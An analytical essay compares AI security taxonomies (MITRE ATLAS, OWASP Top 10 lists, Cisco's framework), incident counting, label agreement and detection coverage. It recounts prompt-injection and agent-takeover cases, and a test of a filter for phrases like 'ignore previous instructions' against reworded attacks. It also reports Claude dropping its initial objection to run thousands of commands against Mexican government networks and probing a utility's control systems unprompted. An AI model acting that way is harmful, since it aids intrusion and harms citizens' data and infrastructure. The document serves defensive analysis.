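- A researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels open to the internet. The researcher could read passwords for connected services and, by chatting with the agent, take full control of the software container it ran in.
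- Researchers published a poisoned "skill", an add-on for OpenClaw, in a public registry. They exploited weaknesses in the registry to make the skill look trustworthy, and it reached more than 4,000 downloads within an hour.
- A researcher found that one click on a malicious link could give an attacker control of the user's computer. This flaw has an entry in the public register, CVE-2026-25253.
- HiddenLayer took over the agent through a web page.

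MITRE combined the cases into one graph to see which techniques recurred. The common ones were direct and indirect prompt injection, use of the agent's tools, and changes to its configuration. MITRE concluded that the worst attacks on such agents may depend less on programming errors than on abuse of features that work as intended, such as the ability to run commands, read passwords and send messages.

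The report was useful to defenders because it appeared while people were still installing OpenClaw and matched most techniques to defences, such as requiring human approval before an agent deletes files or sends data out. For three techniques, including changes to the agent's configuration, MITRE wrote only that it was still investigating.

MITRE's account of OpenClaw shows signs of haste. It says MITRE discovered "seven new techniques unique to OpenClaw", but its table doesn't mark which seven. Several techniques in the table, such as Data from AI Services, had been in ATLAS since September 2025. MITRE also says that people had already demonstrated or realized all of the techniques elsewhere, which seems to contradict "unique".

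A larger problem is that the people attacking OpenClaw in all four cases were researchers. Sundar (2026) wrote in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* that the team had deduced the "chokepoint techniques that adversaries rely on". A technique that recurs across the four cases may be one that criminals would also rely on, or it may just be popular with researchers. MITRE goes further and treats maturity as "a proxy for real-world likelihood", although a Demonstrated grade is weak evidence of what criminals will choose to do.

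### What goes unrecorded

ATLAS requires evidence for every technique, which keeps out a lot of speculation. A contributor who imagines a new threat has to find someone who has made it work, at least in a laboratory. The requirement also makes MITRE's own mistakes easier to spot, such as the odd grade for deepfake phishing, because MITRE lists the frauds in the same entry.

But an attack can only become a public case if someone notices it, understands it and decides to disclose it. The ShadowRay attackers operated for seven months using a weakness that scans did not look for. Victims often have commercial and legal reasons to keep quiet, while security firms gain customers by publishing what they find. The record therefore probably overrepresents attacks demonstrated by researchers, compared with thefts that went unnoticed or undisclosed.

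The bias is clearest for steps that attackers can take in private. Verify Attack means testing an attack before using it, and Create Proxy AI Model means building a stand-in for the target to practise on. Any careful attacker would want to do both. MITRE grades both as Demonstrated, though it acknowledges that an attacker can verify an attack on an offline copy of the model, where the testing is hard to detect. The lack of real cases is therefore much weaker evidence here than it would be for an easily noticed attack, such as flooding a service with requests.

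The ATLAS website now lets users filter the matrix by maturity. A security team that kept only the techniques marked Realized would lose indirect prompt injection, which was the starting point of EchoLeak. OWASP avoided this problem in its 2026 list by ranking prompt injection first despite few recorded incidents. Teams that use the filter would do better to act sooner on Realized techniques while still considering the others.

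### Cisco's objection and the Feasible level

The networking and security company Cisco published a rival taxonomy in *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025), which criticises ATLAS for relying on documented attacks instead of "forward-looking scenarios". Cisco is not a neutral judge, and the report's comparison of frameworks gives Cisco's own a Yes on all seven criteria and ATLAS a Yes on one. It gives ATLAS a No for threats involving tools and multiple agents, although MITRE had listed the misuse of an agent's tools since 2023 and had added a group of entries for agents three months before the report.

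The Feasible level partly addresses the criticism because it covers techniques that no real attacker has been caught using, such as tampering with the hardware that AI models run on. MITRE grades 86 of the 143 entries in the table above as Feasible or Demonstrated, meaning that no real attack supports them. Chang and colleagues are wrong about most of ATLAS if "documented attacks" means real ones, but right if the phrase includes researchers' tests, because even a Feasible technique must have worked for somebody.

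Their point about scenarios is stronger. MITRE applies the levels to single techniques, whereas a scenario is a sequence that leads to some result. The only sequences in ATLAS are its case studies, and each of those requires an incident or an exercise. If someone thinks five feasible techniques could together shut down a hospital, ATLAS has no place to record that until somebody tries it.

Cisco's framework covers more threats than ATLAS, but a reader can't tell from it which ones anyone has tested. It has 19 objectives, 40 techniques and 112 sub-techniques. It lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as one of 25 kinds of harmful content, alongside profanity and unauthorised financial advice. The printed list gives only a name and a number for each kind, with no steps from a model's answer to a weapon and no grade for evidence.

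MITRE could combine the two approaches by accepting hypothetical sequences and grading each step separately. In the hospital example, a reader would then see that attackers had already used some steps, researchers had tested others, and the link between two steps was still a guess.

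## How OWASP ranks ten risks

OWASP ranks every entry on its list for language models, while MITRE does not rank the techniques in ATLAS. Until 2026, OWASP based the ranking on a vote among practitioners. For the newest edition it also counted incidents, and the count and the vote produced different ranks for several entries, including the one at the top.

### How an edition comes about

The group behind the list works in open meetings, and OWASP advertises separate meetings for its workstreams. According to the introduction to the 2023 edition, contributors wrote up 43 possible threats in about a month and cut them to ten in several rounds of voting. A small team then revised each entry, and OWASP opened the result to public review.

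Later editions start from the previous list. According to Respan (2026), a company that sells security testing for AI agents, the 2025 edition (published in November 2024) added System Prompt Leakage and Vector and Embedding Weaknesses. It no longer lists Model Theft, which is now part of Unbounded Consumption, or Insecure Plugin Design, which is now divided between Excessive Agency and Supply Chain.

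OWASP added no entries in 2026 and put new attacks into existing ones. For example, Prompt Injection now covers instructions hidden in an image or sound file, and Improper Output Handling covers insecure code from AI coding assistants. OWASP reasoned that thin new categories would have fragmented the list. But the entries keep getting broader, which was NVISO's complaint about the older list for web applications.

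The hundreds of practitioners who contribute their judgement chose to take part, so the vote reflects what interested specialists worry about, which may differ from what a random sample of companies has suffered. Some also have a commercial stake. Steve Wilson, who led the 2026 edition with Rock Lambros, is chief AI officer at the security company Exabeam, according to *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is* (Constantin, 2026). Security companies also sponsor the project. None of this makes the vote wrong, but people who work mainly on one kind of attack may well rank it highly.

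### The August 2026 list

The table gives the ten entries in order, with each one's place in the 2025 edition.

| 2026 | Entry | What it covers | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt Injection | Input that makes a model behave in ways its developer did not intend | 1 |
| 2 | Sensitive Information Disclosure | Confidential data reaching people who should not have it, through answers, logs or even response times | 2 |
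| 3 | Excessive Agency | More tools, permissions or independence than the task needs, so that a mistaken or manipulated model can do damage | 6 |
| 4 | Supply Chain | Outside models, datasets and software that someone has tampered with or swapped | 3 |
| 5 | Data and Model Poisoning | Corrupted data, in training or in the documents a model looks up, that changes what the model does | 4 |
| 6 | Unbounded Consumption | Uncontrolled use that runs up costs, slows the service or lets someone copy the model | 10 |
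| 7 | Misinformation | Wrong or misleading output that a person or a program acts on | 9 |
| 8 | Hidden Context Exposure | Extraction of the developer's instructions and other text that users are not meant to see | 7 |
| 9 | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | Faults in the similarity search that chooses which documents a model reads | 8 |
| 10 | Improper Output Handling | Software that uses a model's output without checking it | 5 |

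The ninth entry, probably the least familiar, concerns assistants that turn documents into lists of numbers and retrieve the documents whose numbers are closest to the question's. If several customers share one store of these lists, an attacker may be able to infer things about other customers' documents even when the login system works properly, according to SC Media.

The most discussed change was Excessive Agency's rise from sixth to third. An engineer at Keeper Security told the security firm ReversingLabs that most applications in 2024 were chat windows or single-step tools, but that by 2026 agents with memory and file access had become normal. Respan's example of Excessive Agency is an add-on that only needs to read a mailbox but can also send email from it.

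Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, objects to the high ranking. He argues that an AI system needs freedom to act if it is to find and repair its own security gaps, and that limiting this freedom will leave companies less secure. But this is an objection to the remedy, and agents with too many permissions could be a frequent cause of damage even if restricting them is the wrong answer.

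Unbounded Consumption rose from tenth to sixth because OWASP now stresses cost as well as service interruptions. An attacker can trigger very expensive computation for almost nothing, since one request to an agent may lead to dozens or hundreds of further operations. An agent stuck in a loop can run up the same bill without an attacker.

Improper Output Handling fell furthest, from fifth to tenth, even though OWASP widened it in the same edition. It now covers chat windows that automatically fetch any address in a model's answer, which is how the stolen text left the company in EchoLeak. The ranking is relative, and Advait Patel, a security engineer who created another OWASP project, told ReversingLabs that the entry dropped only because everything above it had become more urgent.

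Eight of the ten entries changed places, so their identifiers changed too. LLM06 was Excessive Agency in the 2025 edition and is now Unbounded Consumption, so a test report that cites LLM06 without a year is ambiguous. On August 12, more than a week after the new edition came out, OWASP's main page for the list still presented the 2025 edition as the latest, according to *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* (Eric, 2026), a guide on a Taiwanese IT forum.

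Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) explains that OWASP now uses a single appendix to map the ten risks to nine outside frameworks, including ATLAS, and states the version of each. Fixing the versions keeps the references stable, but those to ATLAS will go out of date quickly because MITRE now updates it every month.

### Combining the vote with the incident record

For the 2026 edition, the project collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. It built classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) to process them, and 6,639 records (86%) contained enough detail to sort. Wilson told ReversingLabs that this was the first time in three years that the project had enough data to influence the decision. He said the risks were purely theoretical when the project made its first list.

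An incident count based on vulnerability databases includes researchers' discoveries as well as attacks, because the databases record flaws whether or not anyone has exploited them. EchoLeak, for example, is in one despite having no known victim.

The vote supplies three quarters of an entry's final weight and the incident data one quarter. The project leaders favoured the vote because they regard the list as a consensus product and didn't want one noisy year of data to override hundreds of practitioners. They think a quarter is enough to move an entry by a tier when the vote and the data differ widely.

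Invicti, Respan and ReversingLabs give these weights in their summaries of the edition, but no formula. The simplest formula would multiply each risk's vote score by 0.75 and its incident score by 0.25, then add the results. The scores below, on a scale from 0 to 10, are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

| Invented risk | Vote score | Incident score | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 7.5 + 0.25 = 7.75 |
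| B | 8 | 6 | 6 + 1.5 = 7.5 |
| C | 5 | 3 | 3.75 + 0.75 = 4.5 |
| D | 4 | 9 | 3 + 2.25 = 5.25 |

Risk A ranks first despite having the fewest incidents of the four. Under these weights, one point in the vote counts as much as three points in the incident record, so A's two-point lead over B in the vote counts as six and outweighs its five-point deficit in incidents. Risk D has the most incidents and the fewest votes, and the incident data raises it only from fourth place to third.

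A's lead depends on the weights. If the data counted for 30% instead of 25%, B would lead with 7.4 to A's 7.3. The project's reasons for favouring the vote don't explain why the data's share should be 25% in particular. If the real scores were as close as these, giving the data slightly more weight could have put a different risk first.

OWASP probably did not just average the two rankings. Prompt injection came first in the vote but outside the top ten on incidents, so its places were first and, at best, eleventh, for a weighted average of 3.5 at best. If Sensitive Information Disclosure came second on both measures, which would fit OWASP's finding that the two measures agree about it, its average would be 2 and it would have taken first place. The published order makes more sense if OWASP used scores that preserve how strongly voters preferred one risk to another.

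### The missing prompt injection incidents

Infosecurity Magazine quotes OWASP's explanation for the gap: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". OWASP calls this a "defense effect". On this view, a low count is a sign that the defenses are working, and the danger would return if companies stopped investing in them.

Doctors reason similarly about polio. It is rare in countries that vaccinate against it, but they know it is dangerous from what it did before the vaccine and what it still does where vaccination lapses. Prompt injection has no comparable earlier period, since by Wilson's own account the first list described theoretical risks. The problem is harder for people assessing AI catastrophes, because the absence of catastrophes could mean either that the safeguards work or that they were never needed.

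Other explanations also fit the low count:

- The classifiers may file an event under its result. EchoLeak began with an injected instruction and ended in a leak, and a program that chooses one label could reasonably choose Sensitive Information Disclosure.
- Vulnerability databases mainly record flaws in particular products, and prompt injection exploits a weakness that language models share.
- Victims may not notice the attack, which also limits the case record behind ATLAS.
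- Criminals may still find older methods, such as stolen passwords, easier.

OWASP could test the first explanation with the data it already has. It could ask reviewers to mark each record filed under disclosure, excessive agency or improper output handling that started with an injection. If many did, the count was low because of how the records were filed, and defenders' effort would explain less of the gap.

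Testing the defence effect itself takes more work. Companies that filter prompts have logs of blocked attempts, and a large number of these would show that attackers are trying. To estimate how many attempts would have succeeded, somebody would also have to run the same attacks against copies of the system without the filter. Another approach is to look where defences are weak. Invicti describes injection through images, audio and video as mostly undefended. If defence keeps the count down, successful attacks should be disproportionately common there and at companies that spend little on security.

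The claim comes without such a comparison, so for now it is a plausible guess. The project's advice also complicates it. Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their injections faster than models are learning to detect them. The project once hoped that careful developers could prevent prompt injection as they prevent SQL injection, an attack in which a visitor types database commands into a web form. Programmers stop that attack by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, but nobody has found an equivalent for language models.

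The two positions are compatible if the useful defences are outside the model. An injected instruction may fool an assistant that has no permission to send email, but then nothing happens that anyone would report. The new edition recommends this approach: "Stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled". In that case, the low count is evidence for limiting permissions, but weak evidence of how well companies prevent injection. Under the published weights, prompt injection would have come first even without an explanation for the low count. The effect of defences on the count is a reason to trust the vote on this entry, but it was not part of the calculation.

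### Misinformation in the vote and in the data

Misinformation ranked near the bottom in the vote and near the top in the incident record, the largest disagreement for any risk. After weighting, it came seventh, two places higher than in 2025.

OWASP treats the gap as a warning. A wrong answer used to stay in a chat window, where a user might notice it, but companies now let models write code, approve actions and direct other agents. Invicti gives the example of an assistant that looks for faults in a program, reports a critical one that doesn't exist and wastes three hours of an engineer's time. The same assistant could do real damage if it had permission to change the live system. Voters may be judging the risk by how people used language models a few years ago.

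The data could also exaggerate the problem. A database of AI harms collects errors that people noticed and reported, and some errors are very easy to notice. When a lawyer cites a court case that a chatbot invented, the other side can discover the error by looking it up. Counting incidents also gives the engineer's lost afternoon the same weight as the theft of a customer database. Voters who ranked misinformation low may have thought it was common but not very harmful.

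OWASP treats the two disagreements differently. It explains why the low number of injections in the record is misleading, but takes the high number of errors at face value. Both judgements may be right. But Patel, who accepts both, also told ReversingLabs that the vote measures what practitioners worry about, while the incidents measure what has gone wrong. Neither directly measures expected damage. That would require multiplying the number of events, including unreported ones, by the damage each one does, and the weighted score contains neither figure.

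### Attacks, weaknesses and outcomes in one ranking

The OWASP list mixes attacks, such as Prompt Injection, with weaknesses in how a developer built the system, such as Excessive Agency and Improper Output Handling, and resulting harms, such as Misinformation and Sensitive Information Disclosure. OWASP acknowledges this mixture in a diagram that Eric describes, which arranges the ten entries in three rings. The outer ring holds the entry points, the middle ring holds "amplifiers" that make an attack worse, and the centre holds the final impacts.

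The amplifiers are Excessive Agency, Hidden Context Exposure, Vector and Embedding Weaknesses, and Improper Output Handling. All four have dashed outlines because they can belong to more than one ring. Excessive Agency, for instance, can also be a way in when a tool the model has already used turns out to be malicious. Of the remaining six, Prompt Injection, Supply Chain, and Data and Model Poisoning are naturally ways in, and Sensitive Information Disclosure, Unbounded Consumption, and Misinformation are impacts.

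The mixture does little harm to a developer who reads the list as a set of reminders, but it matters much more to anyone who counts incidents. For example, 100 hypothetical incidents might include 40 leaks caused by an injection, 30 leaks caused by a badly configured database, and 30 cases in which somebody acted on a model's wrong answer.

| Way of labelling the same 100 invented incidents | Prompt Injection | Sensitive Information Disclosure | Misinformation | Total |
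|---|---|---|---|---|
| By cause where possible | 40 | 30 | 30 | 100 |
| By result | 0 | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| By both | 40 | 70 | 30 | 140 |

Prompt injection is the most common risk in the first row and absent from the second, although both rows cover the same incidents. The counts in the third row add up to more than the number of incidents. A manager who wants to know what share of incidents a new filter might prevent would get 40%, 0% or 29% (40 of 140 labels), depending on how the incidents are filed.

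Comparing ranks raises a similar problem. Companies limit permissions partly to prevent leaks, so the third entry is one of the causes of the second. Fixing the third also reduces the second, so a table of priorities that budgets for each separately counts some of the benefit twice. Eric suggests working from the centre of the diagram outwards, by first deciding which impact would be worst for the system and then blocking the routes to it. A hospital and a shop would then start with different entries, regardless of OWASP's order.

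Many of the ten risks also share remedies. Eric had guessed that about seven would rely on the same few measures: giving a system the least access it needs, checking permissions outside the model, and checking output before using it. He read OWASP's recommended defences and found that six clearly did. The defences for Supply Chain and for Data and Model Poisoning are mostly checks on where models and data come from, and those for Unbounded Consumption are mostly spending limits.

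The mixed categories also make it hard to follow trends. The 2023 list had an entry called Overreliance, about users who trusted a model too much. In 2025 it became Misinformation, and its subject changed from the user's behaviour to the model's output, so the entry's ranks from 2023 to 2026 don't all refer to the same risk. Reddy and Gujral filed EchoLeak's instruction to conceal the email under Overreliance, and it fits Misinformation less well.

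### The Top 10 for Agentic Applications

OWASP published a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications on December 9, 2025, according to CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI*. The list includes attackers hijacking an agent's goal, misuse of tools, abuse of the agent's privileges, poisoned memory and rogue agents. Some entries, such as insecure communication between agents, concern problems that a single chatbot cannot have.

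OWASP divides the two lists by the role of the model. The LLM list applies when the model is a component of an application and other software controls it. The agentic list applies when the model is an actor, with tools it can call, memory that lasts between sessions, and effects that continue after it has answered. The LLM list would cover a program that uses a model to summarise customer reviews, and the agentic list would clearly cover OpenClaw.

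Copilot in EchoLeak is harder to classify. Its search of the victim's files looks like using a tool, but the chat window, not the model, sent the data out. Respan observes that many real incidents are borderline in this way, and OWASP advises reading both lists.

Some entries on the LLM list also blur the distinction between components and actors. Excessive Agency ranks third on this list, which is meant for components, but it covers what a model can do with its tools and permissions, which is close to OWASP's definition of an actor. OWASP has added cross-references to the agentic list from Excessive Agency and Unbounded Consumption. Instructions that an attacker plants in an assistant's memory come under Prompt Injection on the LLM list and Memory and Context Poisoning on the agentic list, so an analyst who adds up incidents across both may count the same attack twice.

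## How reliably the labels are applied and what coverage measures

Security teams use ATT&CK, ATLAS and the OWASP lists to label events, plan tests and record which techniques or risks their defences address. Many organisations map whole sets of security controls onto ATT&CK techniques, as Bergeron and Robbins explain in *Get in Sync with ATT&CK and CTID* (2025). The usual summary is a matrix in which a technique's cell turns green once at least one defence addresses it. The share of green cells is the organisation's *coverage*.

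These uses assume that different people would give the same event the same labels, and that a technique with a green cell would probably fail. Several organisations have labelled the breach of Mexican government systems in the winter of 2025–26, so comparing their labels is a small test of the first assumption.

### One breach under several vocabularies

Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March April 2026* (2026) reports that a single attacker compromised nine Mexican government agencies between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026. The attacker asked Claude, in Spanish, to act as an elite hacker. Claude at first warned about malicious intent but eventually complied and ran thousands of commands on government networks, according to a report on the security firm Gambit Security's findings that Schneier quotes in *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government*. The attacker took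 about 150 gigabytes of taxpayer and voter data, and Anthropic banned the accounts involved.

The attacker also broke into a water and drainage utility. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* reports that Claude identified the utility's industrial control systems as important to critical infrastructure without the attacker pointing this out. Claude then looked for ways to reach them from the office network.

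MITRE added the breach to ATT&CK in October 2026 as a campaign, its term for a set of related intrusions. A campaign entry lists techniques, each with a sentence on what the attacker did. In its entry for an earlier campaign that used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, MITRE applies the label Data from Local System because the attackers had the agent collect passwords and system configurations. An intruder who collected the same data by hand would get the same label. That works for a defender who wants to spot the theft, but most of the information about the AI's part is in the sentences, so counting labels would leave it out.

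OWASP's labels describe the AI in more detail. OWASP included the breach in a round-up of incidents from the first months of 2026 and, according to Claw Times' *OWASP GenAI Exploit Roundup Q1 2026 Agent Security Taxonomy*, gave it three labels: Excessive Agency and Sensitive Information Disclosure from the 2025 LLM list, and Tool Misuse and Exploitation from the agentic list. These indicate that an agent with a lot of freedom did the work and that private data got out.

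None of the three labels fits exactly. Excessive Agency normally describes a developer's mistake, but this attacker wanted Claude to have a lot of freedom, and the agencies had not installed Claude. Sensitive Information Disclosure normally covers leaks from an AI application, whereas these records came from government systems. There is also no label for the point at which Claude stopped objecting, although OWASP's Prompt Injection entry, which covers jailbreaks, or ATLAS's LLM Jailbreak technique could have been used.

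The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor of AI incidents that sorts events by whether an AI system was involved and whether harm followed. It has one entry for the theft, *AI Chatbots Used to Breach Mexican Government Data* (2026), and another titled *AI-Assisted Cyberattack Targets Mexican Water Utility* (2026), although investigators found the evidence for both in the same collection of the attacker's materials. Someone counting incidents could therefore arrive at one (ATT&CK's campaign), two (the OECD's entries) or at least nine (the agencies) without any of the sources being wrong.

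The share of entries under a given label in OWASP's round-ups is also weak evidence of how common that kind of attack is. OWASP (2026) says the round-up is not meant to be exhaustive. An earlier edition mixed real exploits with researchers' discoveries, and OWASP (2025) even listed Sony Music's removal of AI-generated deepfake music.

### Whether two people choose the same labels

The cloud security company Aviatrix has published two pages about the Mexican breach with partly different ATT&CK labels. In the first, the attacker gets in by exploiting software vulnerabilities, and in the second, by using stolen passwords. Both pages list Valid Accounts, the technique of using someone's real login, but only the second lists Brute Force, which means guessing passwords.

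The first page also lists Phishing, which its description of the break-in doesn't mention, and omits Exploit Public-Facing Application, the obvious entry for the break-in it describes. Aviatrix says it identified the techniques "for SEO/filtering", in other words to help people find the page. The page is a poor example of careful analysis, but a program that gathers labels from the web would still collect it.

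Two analysts may disagree because they believe different things happened, or because they apply the entries differently. To isolate the second cause, a researcher can give several people the same written account and have them label it independently. The percentage of matching labels can make agreement look better than it is, since people who use one label very often will match by chance. A standard correction is Cohen's kappa:

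κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of matches and p_e is the share expected by chance. Suppose two analysts each sort 100 incidents into "misuse" and "other". They agree on "misuse" for 50 incidents and on "other" for 20. They disagree on the remaining 30, with each analyst choosing "misuse" for 15 of them. Each has used "misuse" 65 times, so they would be expected to match by chance on 0.65² + 0.35² = 54.5% of incidents. The observed 70% gives a kappa of only 0.34, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

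ATT&CK and ATLAS are harder to test in this way because one event usually gets several labels, and two analysts may choose the same technique but different sub-techniques. A study therefore has to define what counts as a match. A language model can take the same test as the analysts. The natural benchmark is how often the analysts agree with each other, since it makes little sense to expect the model to match one analyst more often than a second analyst does.

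Some studies that sort AI incidents don't describe any check of this kind. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (Huwyler, 2025) sorted 133 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, into nine categories. The incidents dated from May 30 to November 17, 2025. Misuse accounted for 81 (61%) and unreliable outputs, such as invented facts, for 36 (27%). Supply chain problems accounted for seven, and the other six categories for the remaining nine.

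The broad pattern is plausible, since misinformation also ranked near the top of OWASP's own incident record. But Huwyler doesn't mention a second person sorting the incidents, so the paper doesn't show whether someone else would also have arrived at 61%. The paper also contradicts itself about which failures are most common. The method section lists unreliable outputs and biases, but in the results misuse comes first, and there are so few cases of bias that Huwyler suggests companies are not disclosing them.

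Huwyler treats it as validation that every incident fitted a category, but broad categories make that easy to achieve. The misuse category includes deepfakes, disinformation, prompt injection and employees' unapproved use of AI, so EchoLeak and the Mexican breach would share a label, although EchoLeak was an attack on an AI assistant and the Mexican breach was an attack carried out with one.

Fine-grained labels create more opportunities for plain mistakes. In *CORTEX*, Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025) sorted incidents from the same database into 29 groups and matched many of the groups to ATLAS numbers. They list prompt injection as T1546, but its ATLAS number is AML.T0051 (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025, *Securing AI Systems*). T1546 is an ATT&CK technique for making a program run whenever a certain event occurs on a computer. They list deepfakes as T1200, which in ATT&CK means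 plugging a malicious device into a network. None of their numbers has the "AML" prefix that ATLAS uses.

The incident counts in the same table total 624, about half of the more than 1,200 incidents that Muhammad and colleagues say they sorted by hand. Readers can catch both problems only because the table is published in full. These problems don't establish a general error rate, but they show that a label can be wrong even when its identifier looks precise.

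### Where the frameworks overlap and differ

Comparing two frameworks requires the same kind of judgement. Kiribuchi and colleagues at Japan's AI Safety Institute listed 11 attacks on AI systems, sorted by technical method, and matched them to ATLAS and the NIST taxonomy. Few of the attacks had just one counterpart. Training data poisoning matched five entries in ATLAS, and prompt injection matched four in ATLAS and six in NIST.

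Some of this overlap comes from NIST's decision to sort attacks by the attacker's objective. According to Kiribuchi and colleagues, Indirect Prompt Injection and Misaligned Outputs describe the same attacks under different objectives, and Model Poisoning has three separate numbers. Two analysts could therefore label the same attack differently without either making a mistake.

Kiribuchi and colleagues also found gaps in ATLAS. It had no entry for adversarial fine-tuning, in which someone trains a model further to remove its safeguards, or for Rowhammer, which corrupts a computer's memory by reading neighbouring memory cells very rapidly. It also had no entries for attacks that reconstruct a user's prompt from a model's output or infer undisclosed characteristics of people in the training data. MITRE has since added many entries, so some of these gaps may have closed.

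A list of gaps like this is more useful than a table of yes and no answers such as Cisco's, because a reader can check each item and see whether it has since changed. But it doesn't show which gap matters most. Adding four variants of an attack that ATLAS already covers would raise a count of entries more than adding one attack it lacks.

### Why a covered technique may still succeed

MITRE publishes a data file for each ATT&CK campaign that colours the campaign's techniques on the matrix. In the file for the Claude Code campaign, MITRE's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign (C0062)*, each technique the attackers used gets a score of 1 and a colour. A defender can lay this over a map of the organisation's own detections to quickly find techniques that the attackers used and no detection addresses. The overlay is much less informative about techniques marked as covered, because that mark may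 represent anything from one crude rule to a thorough defence.

MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense has tried to measure that difference. It examined 144 detection rules for Windows security logs, written in a common format called Sigma, and found that the rules' ATT&CK labels did not show the depth or quality of detection. In a companion study of Volt Typhoon, a hacking group linked to the Chinese state, the center reported that high technique coverage can hide weaknesses in the underlying detections.

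The Center adds a measure called *implementation coverage*, the share of the ways of carrying out techniques that an organisation's rules catch. Suppose an organisation has one rule for each of ten techniques, and each rule catches one of the four ways to carry out its technique. Technique coverage is then 100%, but implementation coverage is 25%. An intruder who uses only the other three ways will set off no alarms. The rule that watches only for ipconfig.exe has this weakness.

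The quality of a detection rule depends on its robustness, or how hard it is to evade, and its precision, the share of its alarms that are real attacks. A coverage map can show a technique's cell as green even when the rule for it has very low precision. If administrators run ipconfig.exe 999 times for every time an intruder does, a rule that alerts on every use will catch the intruder, but only one in 1,000 of its alarms will be real.

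The Center calls behaviour of this kind an *ambiguous technique*, because an intruder and an employee can leave the same trace. Two analysts may agree that somebody looked up the network settings but disagree about whether it was an attack. In its latest research on the problem, the Center specifies the minimum log records a defender needs and a way to score confidence in a detection. Context is often enough to tell which it was. For example, a web server that suddenly starts looking up network settings is much more suspicious than an administrator doing so.

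AI agents probably make the problem worse. When an agent sends an email, the log may look the same whether the agent was following the user's request or a hidden instruction, and the account and machine will be the usual ones in either case. To tell the difference, a defender needs a record of the text the agent read before it acted.

Coverage figures also change when the vocabulary does. MITRE updates ATT&CK twice a year, and Bergeron and Robbins warn that maps made for one version go out of date with the next. If an organisation covers 80 of 100 techniques and MITRE adds ten that it doesn't cover, its coverage falls from 80% to 73%, although its defences are as good as before. Teams that use ATLAS have to deal with such changes every month.

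### Testing OWASP coverage with reworded attacks

In June 2026, Maiorano, in *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (2026), tested which defences account for coverage of the OWASP list. Maiorano built four small imitation chatbots:

- The first had no defences.
- The second refused messages that matched known attack phrases, such as "ignore previous instructions".
- The third limited the length of answers, allowed only one model and accepted at most five requests a second from each address.
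- The fourth combined these defences, required a login to see its list of tools, and removed passwords and personal data from messages.

A scanner sent each chatbot 17 fixed test attacks covering five of the ten risks in the 2025 edition. The table gives the number of responses that revealed a weakness. Ten repeated runs gave identical numbers because the imitation chatbots always answered the same way.

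| OWASP risk | No defences | Phrase filter | Usage limits | All defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Injection | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sensitive Information Disclosure | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Excessive Agency | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| System Prompt Leakage | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unbounded Consumption | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 40 | 25 | 6 | 0 |

A company that saw only the last column would wrongly conclude that it was protected against all five risks, because part of that protection came from how fast the scanner sent its requests. The usage limits cannot recognise a prompt injection or a leak, but the limit on requests cut the scanner off before those attacks could finish. An attacker could avoid this by sending requests more slowly. Maiorano warns that a company that later raised the limit for its heaviest users could reopen a leak that it never knew the limit was blocking.

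For the second test, Maiorano took 60 attack messages and had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash reword each one five times, keeping the intent but avoiding the original trigger words. The scanner sent the messages slowly enough to stay under the request limit. The phrase filter blocked 4 of 20 prompt injections in their original wording (20%) and 5 of 100 after rewording (5%). For attempts to extract the system prompt, it blocked 2 of 8 in their original wording and 0 of 40 after rewording.

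The samples are small, and the 95% confidence interval for the first figure runs from 8% to 42%. Even so, the filter's largest drop in effectiveness came before any rewording, since it had stopped every prompt injection among the 17 fixed attacks but only a fifth of those in the broader set. The chatbot with all the defences did no better than the filter alone, blocking 6 of the 60 original messages and 5 of the 300 reworded ones, because its other defences protect the tool list and the replies rather than block messages.

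Maiorano also concludes that rewording attacks does not weaken usage limits. But once the scanner slowed down, the limits blocked no attacks in either wording, so rewording had no success rate to reduce. The conclusion is sound only for excessive use, the problem the limits are designed to stop, because a flood of requests costs the same whatever the messages say.

When Maiorano put the full set of defences in front of a real model, also Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share of blocked attacks stayed the same. It is unclear whether the model's own safety training added any protection, because the test recognised a refusal by a fixed phrase or an error code. If Gemini declined a request in its own words, the test would apparently have counted the attack as a success.

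Rewording may also have made some messages harmless, in which case the filter was right to let them through. Maiorano checked only 15 of the 300 by hand and accepts that the drop could be overstated.

The scanner's labels also needed correcting, because an early version filed findings of Sensitive Information Disclosure under System Prompt Leakage. The correction changed the count for each risk but not the totals, so the error would not have been visible in a report that gave only totals.

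### Whether ATLAS should score risks

A coverage percentage gives every technique the same weight, and ATLAS doesn't rank techniques, so it can't correct this. Muhammad and colleagues cite a criticism by Hamon and others that ATLAS classifies threats well but doesn't prioritise them or weight them by impact. Hamon and others also answer the criticism, saying that ATLAS is a threat intelligence tool, not a scoring framework. MITRE leaves the ranking, like severity, to teams that know the system at risk.

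Muhammad and colleagues propose a scoring system of their own, and it illustrates how hard this is to do centrally. They rate likelihood (L) from 0 to 5 by how often a type of incident appears in the AI Incident Database. Impact (I), also from 0 to 5, starts at 4 and moves according to other sources. They then combine the two:

U = 1 − e^(−k·L·I)

The constant k sets how steeply the score rises, and Muhammad and colleagues suggest values of 4 to 5 to emphasize severe risks more strongly. With k = 4, a risk rated 1 for both likelihood and impact scores 0.98, and one rated 5 for both scores 1.00. The formula can distinguish between risks only if the product L·I is first rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

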